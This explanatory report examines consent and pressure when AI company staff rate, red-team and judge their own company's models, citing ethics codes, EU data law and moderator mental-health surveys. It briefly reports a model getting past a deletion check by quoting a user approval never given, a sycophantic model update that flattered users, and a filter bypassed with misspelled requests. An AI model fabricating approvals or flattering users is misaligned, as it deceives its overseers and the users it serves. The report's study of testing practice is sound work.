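# Consent and Pressure When AI Company Staff Test and Rate Their Own Company's Models

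## How AI companies use their own staff to test models

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test each new model before releasing it. Software runs many of the tests, and people do the rest. They score the model's answers, try to provoke harmful ones, use the model in their daily work and advise on whether it is ready. Some of these people work for outside firms, but the companies do much of the testing themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports the two models' test results and says that Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran most of its evaluations of them in-house.

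An in-house tester is anyone on an AI company's payroll who rates or attacks its models, as a main job or an extra task. The person who asks for this work usually also controls the tester's pay, promotion and dismissal, so staff may find it hard to refuse or to report a fault that would delay a launch. This pressure can spoil the test data and affect who is harmed by distressing work.

### The four tasks

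Rating means scoring or labelling a model's outputs, for example as harmful or harmless. A rater might read two answers to a question about self-harm and pick the safer one. These choices often become training data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is trained. The company trains the model on ideal responses, then has it write its own answers, scores them with a set of "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Human ratings can supply one of these signals, and wrong ratings then train the wrong behaviour into the model. Other ratings are used as test scores. When Anthropic tested for chemical and biological weapons risk, experts worked out scenarios with the model, then scored how much it had helped from 0 to 4 and how feasible the plan was from 0 to 3.

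Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful or forbidden output, so that the company can record the fault and fix it. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, divides the work into four steps in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024): assemble the team and set its aims, write attacks and enter them, see which ones succeed, and act on the findings. In its example, a social media platform plans to offer children a chatbot that can make pictures and sound. Testers try to get pornography out of it and discover that misspelled requests get past the filter, so the platform extends its list of prohibited prompts. Companies can also use the results to retrain a model. The business software company Salesforce notes in *AI Red Teaming* that sessions in which testers attack one category of risk at a time can yield enough pairs of prompts and answers to do this.

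In 2026, Anthropic had its internal STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) Fellows help with red-teaming for the first time. They tried to design, with the model's help, a new or enhanced biological agent capable of mass harm. The model contributed a good deal to the design, but the finished plans were rated only marginally feasible. Anthropic drew on this and other red-teaming when it concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon.

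The third task is to try the product before launch. At OpenAI, "internal experts" talk to each new model in what the company informally calls vibe checks. In April 2025 they tried an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, and OpenAI launched the update. The model turned out to be markedly sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. The company began withdrawing the update within days and called the launch the wrong decision. It has since promised to block a launch if testers have such concerns, even when the test results are good, which gives testers more influence over launches than they had before.

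Staff can also produce evidence about a model's safety without meaning to test it, by using it for their ordinary work. Anthropic's employees use unreleased models for research and engineering, and the company monitors the contents of that traffic. In one case, the company found through this monitoring that Fable 5.1 had got past a check on deletions by quoting an approval that the user had never written.

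Lastly, companies ask staff for a professional judgement that counts towards a decision about risk or release. In early 2026 Anthropic asked 16 of its staff, among other things, whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The company based its finding that the model could not automate research mainly on their answers, according to the evaluation group METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic relied on opinion because its models had outgrown most of the automated tests for this ability. It did so again in September, when it named its own daily use of Mythos 5.1 as the most significant factor in judging that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. As models get better at the automated tests, these judgements depend more on what employees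 are willing to tell their employer.

### Why companies turn to employees

One reason companies test models with their own staff is secrecy, because they have less to negotiate with employees than with outside evaluators. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, out of concern for trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). METR worked on its review under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

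Red-teamers also often need access to a version of the model without its safeguards, because the finished product's refusals would hide what it can do. Companies have good reason to restrict these versions, though they sometimes share them. Anthropic's weapons tests used outside panels as well as internal ones. OpenAI has said it will let outside groups assess models during training instead of only before launch, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, reported that the company had named no partner and set no terms of access.

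Companies can also get answers from their own staff faster than from outside reviewers. A manager can put a question to colleagues the same afternoon, while METR's review of one section of one Anthropic report took more than seven weeks, from the first confidential documents on March 6 to the finished versions on April 27. Speed matters when a company updates a model often, as OpenAI did when it released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

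The argument for using staff because of their expertise is more mixed. Nobody is better placed than Anthropic's researchers to judge whether a model could do their job, and OpenAI's vibe-checkers know in detail how the company wants its models to behave. But Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) doubt that technical knowledge is enough to recognise harm in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, an essay from Microsoft's research arm. Employees may have little training in languages, law, history or ethics, and their employers do not reward it. Salesforce's further reason for using employees is that they want to be more involved and bring a wide range of experience. That may well be true of many of them, but it is weak evidence that any particular employee could have refused to take part.

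### Who does the work

Red-teaming means different things to staff in different roles. A specialist on a dedicated red team chose the work and has a professional reputation for finding faults, so a damaging discovery is a success, at least in principle. An employee hired as a rater is employed to read and score outputs, so refusing the material comes close to refusing the job, although a frank job advertisement would have given some warning.

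Some employees test models only occasionally. Salesforce runs hackathons, in which a large group attacks a model for a set period, and bug bounties, which pay an award for each fault someone reports. An engineer who joins in for an afternoon did not take the job to read hateful or violent text, may have had no training for it, and may be testing a product that close colleagues built. In principle, this engineer is the easiest participant to excuse, but how easy it feels to decline depends on who sent the invitation and who else accepted.

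Contractors do this work through an outside firm or platform and are not on the AI company's payroll. Anthropic uses workers from such platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack its models. Meta's contractors reportedly used fake teenage accounts to try high-risk prompts on rival chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini (Ticong, 2026, *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*). Contractors and staff differ in their pay, their conditions and the pressure they face. An employee risks a career inside the company, while a contractor may risk only the next assignment but has less to fall back on. Evidence about one group therefore may not apply to the other. Gillespie and colleagues observe that companies are increasingly moving red-teaming from employees to outside vendors.

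### What counts as pressure

Suppose a manager asks an engineer to spend Friday getting a model to describe torture. If the manager threatens to fire the engineer for refusing, that is coercion, which means getting agreement by threatening harm. Undue influence is harder to recognise because there is no open threat. It means getting agreement through an excessive reward or through authority that the person feels unable to resist. Even if the manager asks politely and means it, the engineer may feel unable to refuse someone who will write their performance review next month.

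Voluntariness is the degree to which a person could have refused, or could stop, without penalty. Being able to stop matters because an engineer who agreed freely may later want to leave. Gillespie and colleagues think that employees "may not be in a position to refuse" a request to red-team, but they offer this as an observation, without survey evidence.

Candor means reporting what one found or thinks, including what a manager would rather not hear. Volunteering does not guarantee it. A reluctant employee who was required to test a product may report every fault, including one that an enthusiastic volunteer might not mention because a friend built the product. Exposure, finally, is the amount, frequency and kind of disturbing material that a worker sees or produces. Red-teamers do both, since they have to invent the requests as well as read the replies, and their mental health may suffer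 as a result.

### How pressure could spoil the data

Pressure can damage test results in three ways. The first is that people who would have refused take part anyway and do the work poorly. A rater who cannot bear to read a passage closely may skim it and mark it harmless. A reluctant red-teamer may stick to mild attacks. Both failures make the model look safer than it is, since a low count of successful attacks can result from a half-hearted attacker as well as from a robust model. Ofcom warns that inexperienced reviewers miss or misjudge harmful output, and reluctance would plausibly add to the problem. In a small group, one person's weak effort could change the result a great deal. Two of the chemistry experts in Anthropic's 2026 tests rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0, though nothing suggests that reluctance explains the gap.

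The second route is that people who object drop out, by declining, changing teams or resigning, and leave a skewed sample behind. Suppose twenty employees rate a certain kind of insult, and only the five who have been targets of it, or 25 per cent, call it harmful. If four of those five drop out, the figure falls to one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent, although neither the model nor anyone's opinion has changed. Social media offers a partial precedent. Gillespie and colleagues recall that platforms that began by having their own employees judge content often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced. The cause there was mostly who worked at the companies in the first place, but the effect on the judgements would be much the same. Making refusal easy protects staff but may worsen the skew, unless the company finds other people with the same knowledge.

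The third route is that people find faults and then soften or withhold them. Anthropic's survey of 16 staff shows how this could happen without anyone intending it. Five respondents at first gave answers that implied a higher risk than the lowest option on the form. Anthropic then messaged those five directly to clarify their answers, and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. METR objected that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. Even without pressure, a company that double-checks only the alarming answers will correct mistakes in one direction and leave those in the other uncorrected.

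The form was also biased in the same direction. Its question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", and its lowest option was a chance of under 50 per cent, so someone who put the chance at 40 per cent had to choose the same answer as someone who put it near zero. Anthropic's summary also implied that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) considered this a significant issue in its original review. METR saw no sign that the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, although it had only summaries to work from. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence from outside the company. The episode shows that a staff survey can be open to pressure, but it is unclear whether pressure changed any answers in this case.

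OpenAI's sycophancy case does not fit the third route neatly, because the testers did speak up and the company overruled them. "Slightly off" may have been all they noticed, or some may have thought worse of the model and put it mildly. Readers can't tell which from the published account, because the testers' employer wrote it.

### The shortage of direct studies

Very few researchers have studied in-house testers directly. In a 2024 workshop proposal, *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Milton and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, found few, if any, studies of red-teaming itself. They pointed out that non-disclosure agreements often hide the practice. Companies' own documents describe the tasks in some detail but contain much less about whether anyone declined them.

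Most of the evidence is therefore indirect. Ethical codes and employment law set out what free consent would require. Surveys and clinical interviews of content moderators, the workers who review users' posts and decide whether they break a platform's rules, record how similar material affects people, and experiments test ways of reducing the harm. Interviews with AI red-teamers are more directly relevant, though they often mix employees with contractors and volunteers. Research on speaking up at work is relevant to how candid staff are. Reported cases inside AI companies and court, pay and contract records document what happened to particular people, usually after something had gone wrong.

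## Whether employees can freely consent: arguments, codes and law

Medicine has the most developed rules on asking subordinates to volunteer, because hospitals and drug companies often want to study their own employees. Hardly any of these rules bind an AI company that tests its own model, but they set out the conditions that must be met before an employee's agreement could count as free.

### Why a subordinate's yes is unreliable

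The bioethicist David Resnik (2016), in *Employees as Research Participants*, classed employees who take part in their employer's research as vulnerable because the workplace leaves them open to coercion and undue influence. Lynch, Lundin and Meagher (2021), in *Ethical Inclusion of Health Care Workers in Covid‐19 Research*, restate his reasons. Employees may worry that refusing will harm them at work or hope that agreeing will bring a reward, and those who agree may expose their health records or other sensitive information to colleagues and managers. Higgins (2013), in training slides on employees as participants, lists extra time off, a preferred schedule and better assignments as examples of such rewards.

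Red-teaming raises the same worries. An engineer may fear being seen as squeamish, or hope that a good session will earn them a place on the launch team. Privacy is also a concern, because anyone who reads a log of the engineer's attacks can see which insults they thought of and which subjects they could not continue with.

Employees can feel pressured to agree even when no manager threatens them. Wenzhou-Kean University's *Research in the Workplace* (2024) warns researchers that employees tend to see an employer as an authority to whom they owe deference. Perceived pressure alone is enough to put a free choice in doubt, so a manager learns little from employees' agreement. Suppose six people in a department of ten would gladly red-team a model and four would rather not. The manager gets six volunteers if refusing feels safe but ten if it feels risky, and may well take the full turnout as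 a sign of enthusiasm.

The University of Michigan's *Protection of vulnerable populations in research* distinguishes vulnerable people who have difficulty making decisions from those whose position exposes them to pressure. A well-paid AI researcher fits only the second description. Lynch and colleagues add that even staff with a lot of independence in their daily work can fear losing contracts or privileges. Bargaining power helps, since a researcher with two job offers can refuse more easily than a junior rater whose work visa depends on the company.

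In the United States, the federal regulations on research with people, known as the Common Rule, require researchers to seek consent only in circumstances that minimise the possibility of coercion or undue influence. The regulations define neither term. Ethics committees often turn to the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of principles by a national commission, which defines coercion as an overt threat. Very little workplace pressure involves an overt threat, so most difficult cases fall under undue influence.

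The Common Rule also calls for special care with vulnerable groups. Its examples include people with impaired decision-making and people who are economically disadvantaged, but not employees. According to Lynch and colleagues, federal guidance advises caution about enrolling employees but suggests no particular protections, and review boards and sponsors have each taken their own approach.

Resnik proposes safeguards, which the research-review company WCG lists in *Employees as research participants*. The direct supervisor should have no part in recruitment, consent or running the study. The consent form should state that the employee's decision will not affect appraisals, employment or benefits. Researchers can also code the data so that the supervisor never sees a named employee's results. Coding is more reliable than the promise about appraisals, because a manager who knows who refused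 can break that promise without anyone noticing, perhaps without meaning to.

Resnik opposes an outright ban on employee participation, arguing that it could harm employees' welfare and freedom. Lynch and colleagues agree, especially where a study might benefit its participants. Iowa State University (2023) is stricter and allows researchers to include subordinates only when the science requires it. Some of AI companies' reasons for using staff would meet that standard better than others. Asking Anthropic's researchers whether a model could do their work is close to necessary. Engineers who are asked to write abusive prompts because they are nearby and can start immediately are chosen for convenience, which Lynch and colleagues regard as a poor reason for selecting anyone.

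### Hierarchy in the medical codes

Drug trials in many countries follow a guideline on good clinical practice that regulators and drug companies agreed through the International Council for Harmonisation. Its older version, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline for good clinical practice E6(R2)*, counts people as vulnerable if hope of benefit or fear of retaliation from senior members of a hierarchy, whether justified or not, may unduly influence their willingness to volunteer. The examples include subordinate laboratory staff and pharmaceutical industry employees, along with soldiers and people in detention.

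The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) keeps this definition almost word for word. The revised guideline, which took effect in the European Union in July 2025, no longer lists patients with incurable diseases among its further examples of vulnerable people, but it still lists the employees. It also forbids investigators and their staff to coerce or unduly influence anyone to join a trial or stay in one. Participants may withdraw at any time without penalty and without giving a reason.

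The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, revised in 2024, requires that consent be sought by someone qualified and independent of the relationship when a potential participant depends on the researcher or might agree under duress. A supervisor, however friendly and tactful, would not meet this requirement because of their position over the employee.

An engineer whose employer wants its model tested closely fits the ICH description, but the guideline covers trials of medicines, so it has no legal force over an AI company. These codes also prohibit little. They let an organization recruit its own members, provided that it changes who asks them and what happens if they refuse.

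### Consent to an employer under EU data law

European data protection law is more sceptical that employees can consent freely. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation needs one of six lawful grounds to process personal data, one of which is consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, says in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) that because employees depend on their employer, they are unlikely to be able to refuse without fear, or a real risk, of suffering for it. The Board doubts that staff could respond freely even to a request to fill out an assessment form. It concludes that consent "cannot and should not" be the lawful basis for most data processing at work.

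The Board does allow exceptions, and gives the example of a film crew that wants to record in part of an office. The employer asks everyone who sits there for permission. Those who decline get equivalent desks elsewhere in the building during filming and are not penalized, so employees can consent freely.

The Greek data protection authority fined the accounting firm PwC over its handling of employee data. The law firm Birketts discusses the limits of consent at work in its note on the case, *Greek data protection authority fines PwC over unlawful processing*.

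However, this law governs only personal data. In the EU it would cover a recording of a tester's face, like those for which xAI asked staff to sign release forms, and a log that links each attack to a named employee, but it would not stop a manager from assigning the attacks. If consent is invalid, the employer may still be able to process the data on another lawful ground, such as its legitimate interests, but must then be able to defend the processing as fair, necessary and proportionate. That may protect staff better than a form they felt obliged to sign, though it can also leave them with no say.

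### Whether testing a model is research on people

The medical codes protect research subjects, and it is not obvious that an in-house tester is one. The Common Rule applies only to institutions that accept federal funds or agree to follow it, which excludes many private companies. But its definitions are widely used outside those institutions, and they are the usual test of who counts as a research subject.

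That test requires the activity to be research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. It also requires a human subject, "a living individual about whom" the investigator obtains information, typically by interacting with the person, and then uses or analyses it. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, worked out what "about" implies for crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks for AI researchers through online platforms. On their reading, a worker who marks the nouns and verbs in a sentence is not a human subject, because the information comes from the worker but is about the sentence.

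Their argument starts from the fact that researchers often label small datasets themselves. A crowdworker who does the same task should be classified the same way, because the classification should depend on the activity, not on who does it. So either both are subjects or neither is, and nobody thinks that researchers who label their own data are experimenting on themselves. A rule that counted these researchers as subjects would also cover every member of every research team, since colleagues constantly give each other information that ends up in the research. Kaushik and colleagues call this absurd and conclude that the crowdworker is extra labour for the team. The argument fits in-house testers even better, as many of them already belong to the research team.

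The same kind of task can count as human-subjects research if the researchers want to learn about the workers. In one experiment Kaushik worked on, one group of crowdworkers wrote questions about a passage for 15 cents each. A second group tried to write questions that a model would answer wrongly, and earned another 15 cents each time it did. The team compared the two groups' questions to see how the set-up had changed people's behaviour. The workers were therefore human subjects, even though the second group was doing something close to red-teaming.

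Kaushik and colleagues also discuss a project in which crowdworkers prompted a chatbot to give unsafe replies so that its developers could train safer models. These workers may not have been human subjects, because the project was about the chatbot. But the developers also categorized the offensive language the workers had typed. Someone could use that data to work out which workers were inclined to use, or skilled at using, a particular kind of abuse.

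In-house testing divides along the same line:

| What the company does | What it learns about | Human subject? |
|---|---|---|
| Has staff label answers harmful or harmless, then trains on the labels | The model's answers | Probably not |
| Has staff attack the model and counts the successes | The model | Probably not |
| Asks staff whether the model could replace a junior researcher | The model, through their opinions | Probably not |
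| Compares how men and women on staff rate the same insults | The staff | Yes, if the aim is general knowledge |
| Tests whether shorter sessions reduce testers' distress | The staff | Yes, if the aim is general knowledge |
| Sorts testers' own prompts by type of abuse, under their names | Both | Unclear |

Ethics committees disagree about how to read the rule. Whittier College's board says that interviews about things, products or policies may not count as research on human subjects, while Loyola University's board counts nearly any published project that collects data by interacting with people. Many researchers appear not to raise the question. Of 703 papers using crowdworkers at the leading language-technology conferences between 2015 and 2020, only 14 mentioned an ethics review or an exemption from one.

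Kaushik and colleagues also found a loophole. One team can collect data from workers, analyse only what it reveals about the model, and release the rest without names. A second team can then use that data to study the workers without contacting them. Review may not be required for either project, although it would be for a single project that did both. They propose closing part of the gap by adding the word "releases" to the rule. An AI company could unintentionally do something similar if it gathered ratings to train a model and later used the same file to find out which raters were lenient.

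Falling outside the definition of a human subject does not make an employee's agreement freer. When Anthropic went back to five employees whose survey answers implied a higher risk, it was asking about the model, so on this reading the five were probably not human subjects. METR's worry about pressure in those conversations was still just as reasonable.

### The case that taking the job is consent

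If testers are workers and not research subjects, research consent may be the wrong thing to ask for. Nurses sit with dying patients and police officers attend fatal crashes without signing a consent form at the start of each shift. They knew roughly what the job involved, accepted it in return for pay and training, and can resign. Treating them as unable to agree to their own work would be condescending, and it would make the work very hard to organise because night shifts have to be staffed. Anyone who joins a red team has accepted disturbing text in much the same way.

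On this view consent is also a weak form of protection. Someone who badly needs the money will sign almost anything, and the signature may then be used to excuse bad conditions. Workplace safety rules set a minimum that applies whether or not the worker agrees, and employers who neglect it can be liable for mental injury. These rules protect timid employees as well as assertive ones. Kaushik and colleagues similarly would protect workers who are not human subjects through rules on employment, workplace safety and labour practices, rather than widen the definition of a subject to include them.

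Courts once readily inferred that workers had consented to the dangers of their jobs. In *Farwell v. Boston and Worcester Railroad* (1842), the highest court of Massachusetts refused damages to a train driver who had lost a hand through a fellow employee's mistake. It reasoned that he had accepted the ordinary risks of the job and that his wages reflected them. In England, the House of Lords set a limit in *Smith v Baker* (1891). A labourer had kept working although he knew that a crane was swinging stones above his head, and one fell on him. The Lords held that knowing about the danger and continuing to work did not by itself prove that he had agreed to bear the risk.

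The argument is strongest for hazards that a person knew about when accepting the job, so it works well for a specialist red-teamer. It works less well for a rater who was hired to compare text summaries and now receives violent images, and hardly at all for a software engineer whose manager adds a day of red-teaming two years into the job. If the engineer's contract includes a line about other duties as required, the company may be entitled to assign the work, but the engineer could not have learned of the hazard from that line. The engineer's position is like that of a police department's accountant whom the chief asks to sort photographs of murder victims. Having joined the police does not settle whether the accountant consented to that task.

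A well-known philosophical test of coercion shows why the timing matters. In Alan Wertheimer's version, as *Payment in challenge studies* presents it, the proposal must threaten to leave the person worse off than they would otherwise be, and the person must have no reasonable alternative to complying. The first condition depends on what the person could otherwise expect. A red-teamer who refuses to attack any model has stopped doing the job, so when the company stops paying, it is arguably just ending the exchange. The engineer could have expected to keep the job without attacking anything, so for the engineer the same dismissal is a threat. The second condition seems too lenient on the manager, because an engineer with several job offers has a reasonable alternative and would therefore not count as coerced even by an open threat of dismissal.

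Resigning is a drastic way to avoid one afternoon's work. Drug trials offer a better model for handling added tasks. The European Medicines Agency's revised guideline requires investigators to promptly tell participants about new information that might affect their willingness to continue, and to record whether they still want to. An AI company could do the same whenever a rater's material changes from text to video, or an engineer's duties grow to include red-teaming.

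So the argument that taking the job amounts to consent succeeds for people who knew what the work was when they took it, but even for them it doesn't address the quality of the results. Shorter sessions and good counselling may keep a reluctant tester well, but they will not make that tester search hard for faults or report them frankly. A company that wants accurate results therefore has a reason to prefer willing testers, whatever the law requires.

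### Two cases from medicine

In 2004 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk announced that his laboratory had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. The work used a large number of human eggs, and donating them involves hormone injections and a surgical procedure. That year *Nature* reported that a doctoral student in the laboratory had described giving her own eggs but then withdrew the statement. Hwang denied it. In November 2005 he admitted that two junior researchers had been donors, but said that he had turned down their offers and learned of the donations only afterwards. Investigators at Seoul National University, where he worked, reported in January 2006 that he had accompanied one of them to the hospital. They also found that his team had given female staff a form for agreeing to donate eggs voluntarily.

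The two women may have sincerely wanted to help. A form that comes from the head of the laboratory cannot show this, because a junior researcher with serious doubts had strong reasons to sign it too. Hwang's denials also illustrate a problem with evidence about consent inside an organisation. The person best placed to know how staff came to agree may be the one with the most to lose by describing it accurately. (The investigators found that Hwang's team had fabricated its stem-cell results as well, but nothing ties the fraud to the way he obtained the eggs.)

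The second case involves far more people. In September 2020 Yin Weidong, chief executive of the Chinese vaccine maker Sinovac, told Reuters that about 90 per cent of the company's employees and their families had taken its experimental COVID-19 vaccine. The vaccine was still in trials, but China's emergency-use programme permitted the injections. Yin said that vaccination was voluntary and that the company had offered it to roughly 2,000 to 3,000 people. Some employees of the state-owned company Sinopharm, including senior executives, had received shots even earlier, before the government approved trials in people, the Associated Press reported in July.

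Sinovac's uptake could reflect either pressure on staff or their own keenness, since they knew the product well, a pandemic was under way and they could get no other vaccine. Lynch and colleagues argue that a lack of good alternatives does not in itself make a decision involuntary, and they expect many health workers to want to join COVID-19 studies. If 2,500 people had the offer, about 250 did not take it up, so refusing was evidently possible. How the company treated those 250 would be better evidence of voluntariness than the uptake is, and the claim that the scheme was voluntary came from the man who ran it. The Sinopharm executives who went first make voluntariness harder to judge. They shared the risk, which is to their credit, but they also showed their subordinates what a loyal employee would do.

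A vaccine might protect the person who volunteers to test it, but an AI tester gets no comparable benefit from a day of reading abuse. If nine in ten employees agreed to do that, self-interest would therefore be a weaker explanation.

### One Friday, with one thing changed at a time

Suppose a manager tells a team of six on Monday that they will spend Friday, from nine to five, prompting a new model to produce abusive text, "if everyone is happy with that". No other work is planned for that day. The manager can see who agrees, and all six nod.

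Someone outside the team's reporting line could send a general invitation and let interested people reply. Lynch and colleagues recommend this for hospital staff, and advise against recruitment by anyone in the employee's chain of supervisors or immediate working group. It gives people time to think and spares them from having to refuse their boss in front of others. A teammate would be a poor substitute for the outsider. Northeastern University's *Research involving employees, colleagues, and/or subordinates* (2025) points out that colleagues may agree for the sake of a friendship or a good working relationship. A large gap remains even with an outside recruiter, because the manager will still see who attends.

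A manager can ask staff to take part but have the replies go to someone else, who passes on no names. This addresses both fear of reprisal and hope of favour, because managers cannot punish or reward a decision they don't know about. A senior co-worker led the Irish public health study *A snapshot on a journey from frustration to readiness*, so a researcher from outside the organisation handled all contact with staff and kept the study's leaders from learning who took part and who declined. Replies handled this way are confidential but not anonymous, because the go-between knows the names, which is useful if a tester later needs help.

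In a team of six, however, refusals will not stay secret. A manager who sees one person still at their desk during a Friday session knows who refused. The company could invite sixty people from several teams and spread the sessions over a fortnight, or let people do the work from home. It would then be much harder for a manager to tell whether someone who missed a session had refused or was on holiday.

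The third change is to offer other work. Northeastern University's *Research involving employees* (2023) describes the usual solution to a similar problem, that of teachers recruiting their own students. If joining a study is the only way to earn extra credit, the teacher is unduly influencing the students, and a comparable alternative assignment minimises the problem. On Friday, people who prefer not to read abuse could test the same model's answers about tax law. They would then lose less by refusing, like the office workers in the EDPB's example who were offered equivalent desks. It also helps to hide who refused, because everyone is testing something. But the two tasks have to count equally at appraisal time, and the tax group is still at a disadvantage if only the red-teamers get to present their findings to the executives.

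The last of the four changes is to let testers stop midway. It is the only one that can reduce a tester's exposure once the work has begun, and someone who agrees in the morning cannot know how the material will feel by the afternoon. In drug trials, investigators may make a reasonable effort to find out why someone is leaving, so long as they respect the person's right not to explain. The same rule would suit a red team, because a tester who has to justify leaving to the manager is likely to stay.

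Stopping early affects the results, so the company has to record it. Suppose six testers would each make 40 attacks in a full day, and one attack in ten finds a fault. Together they would make 240 attacks and find 24 faults. If two of them leave halfway through, the team makes 200 attacks and finds about 20. Reporting only the number of faults would then make the model look safer when it hasn't changed. Reporting the rate solves this, unless the two who left were getting the worst replies, in which case the rate falls as well. A note of when each person stopped, and on what kind of material, would let readers see the problem and should not need names.

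Of the four changes, hiding refusals and offering equal work probably do the most to keep participation voluntary. A neutral messenger achieves little if the manager reads the attendance list afterwards. None of the changes does much to relieve the pressure on one reluctant person in a team where the other five are eager. Wenzhou-Kean University's guidance mentions this subtle pressure, which arises when everyone else in a department takes part. *Ethical Considerations for Enrolling “Invested Parties” in Large-Scale Clinical Studies*, which draws on the American long-COVID programme RECOVER, suggests giving junior staff an independent support person who checks that their decision is voluntary. That would be a lot of trouble for a single Friday session, but it seems proportionate for a rota that exposes the same junior engineer to abusive text every month.

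## Surveys and clinical interviews of content moderators

Researchers know much more about the mental health of content moderators than of in-house testers. Moderators often judge hundreds of posts a shift, so their health gives some idea of how regular rating or red-teaming could affect an employee.

For *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators*, Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2023) interviewed 11 paid moderators whose work included viewing child sexual abuse material. The moderators described intrusive thoughts set off by situations that resembled what they had seen at work. They also reported avoiding children and becoming cynical, anxious and detached. These symptoms fit secondary trauma, in which contact with other people's suffering causes trauma symptoms. The interviews describe the harm, but 11 are too few to estimate how common it is.

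### What the questionnaires measure

Surveys of moderators mostly use short questionnaires with cut-off scores. Test developers usually choose the score that best separates people whom clinicians have diagnosed with a condition from people without a diagnosis. Someone who scores above the cut-off may well have the condition, but only a proper assessment can confirm that.

| Scale | What respondents rate | Range | Cut-offs |
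|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-10 | General distress in the past week, including anxiety, depression and risk to self | 0–40 | 11: clinical range; 13: possible depression; 25: severe distress |
| Short Warwick-Edinburgh scale | Positive feelings in the past two weeks | 7–35 | 19.5 or less: low wellbeing; 27.5 or more: high |
| PDS-5 | Symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in the past two weeks | 0–80 | 27.5: probable PTSD |
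| PHQ-9 | Symptoms of depression in the past two weeks | 0–27 | 10: probable major depression |
| SSS-8 | Headaches, stomach trouble and other bodily complaints in the past week | 0–32 | 8: moderate or worse |
| AUDIT | Drinking and its effects | 0–40 | 8: hazardous drinking |

The cut-offs are not very high. Each CORE-10 item is scored from 0 to 4, so a 2 on six items and a 1 on a seventh add up to 13. A moderator going through a divorce might reach that score without having seen anything disturbing at work.

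### How many moderators report distress

Ruth Spence and colleagues at Middlesex University in London ran one of the first large surveys, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (2024). They recruited moderators through professional networks and social media and encouraged them to share the survey link with colleagues. They did not ask moderators who they worked for, to protect their anonymity. Of the 213 people who started the survey, 188 completed the CORE-10 and 167 finished the whole survey. About half were women, and on average they had been moderating for more than four years.

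On the CORE-10, 53.0 per cent of the moderators scored above 11, 47.6 per cent scored 13 or more, and 34.6 per cent fell in the moderate-to-severe range. Just over a quarter (27.4 per cent) had low wellbeing, compared with about 15 per cent of the general population. Gonzalez and Matias (2024), in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, report that over half of the moderators scored 13 or more, but it was the share scoring above 11 that exceeded half.

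The people whom the job has hurt most may be the keenest to answer a survey shared through an open link. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, therefore repeated the survey inside one international company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. About 200 moderators worked there and 160 responded. The respondents were younger than the first group, mostly male and mostly in Asia, and had been in the job for less than two years on average.

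The rate of distress was lower in this company but still high. About a third (33.75 per cent) scored 13 or more on the CORE-10, and 24.4 per cent were in the moderate-to-severe range, rounded up to "over a quarter" in the paper's abstract. In an earlier survey, 17.2 per cent of British students were in that range. Low wellbeing, at 28.8 per cent, was about as common as in the first survey.

In *I've Seen Enough* (2025), University of Washington psychologists Gauthier, Ali and colleagues surveyed 166 moderators, targeting recruitment at India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They used questionnaires for specific disorders instead of general distress. The moderators spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material, and about two-thirds handled child abuse content. On the questionnaires, 48.5 per cent met the cut-off for depression, 68.7 per cent for bodily complaints and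 18.3 per cent for hazardous drinking.

For PTSD the share was 25.9 per cent, or 43 people. Among the 90 respondents who reported a trauma that could qualify for the diagnosis, it was 47.8 per cent, a figure the paper in one place wrongly applies to the whole sample. The American psychiatric manual counts repeated or extreme exposure to the details of traumatic events as such a trauma, but accepts exposure through a screen only if it is part of someone's work.

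### What a comparison group and diagnostic interviews add

Gauthier and colleagues compare their results with rates in the general population, where between 2.2 and 10.4 per cent of people have major depression in a given year. This exaggerates the gap, because the population figures come from diagnostic interviews, which tend to find fewer cases than questionnaires do. The second half of their study is more informative. They recruited 19 moderators in the Seattle area and a comparison group of 26 data labellers and technical support workers from the same area who did not expect to see distressing material. The two groups were similar in age, education, pay and working hours.

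On the questionnaires, 42.1 per cent of the moderators passed the cut-off for depression, but so did 30.8 per cent of the comparison group. For PTSD the shares were 26.3 and 15.4 per cent. With so few people, either gap could be due to chance. More of the comparison group passed the cut-off for hazardous drinking, at 38.5 per cent against 10.5 per cent of moderators. Support workers may not be an ideal comparison, since they deal with frustrating customers all day, but many technology workers pass these cut-offs without moderating anything. Only bodily complaints were reliably more common among moderators, at 89.5 per cent against 50 per cent.

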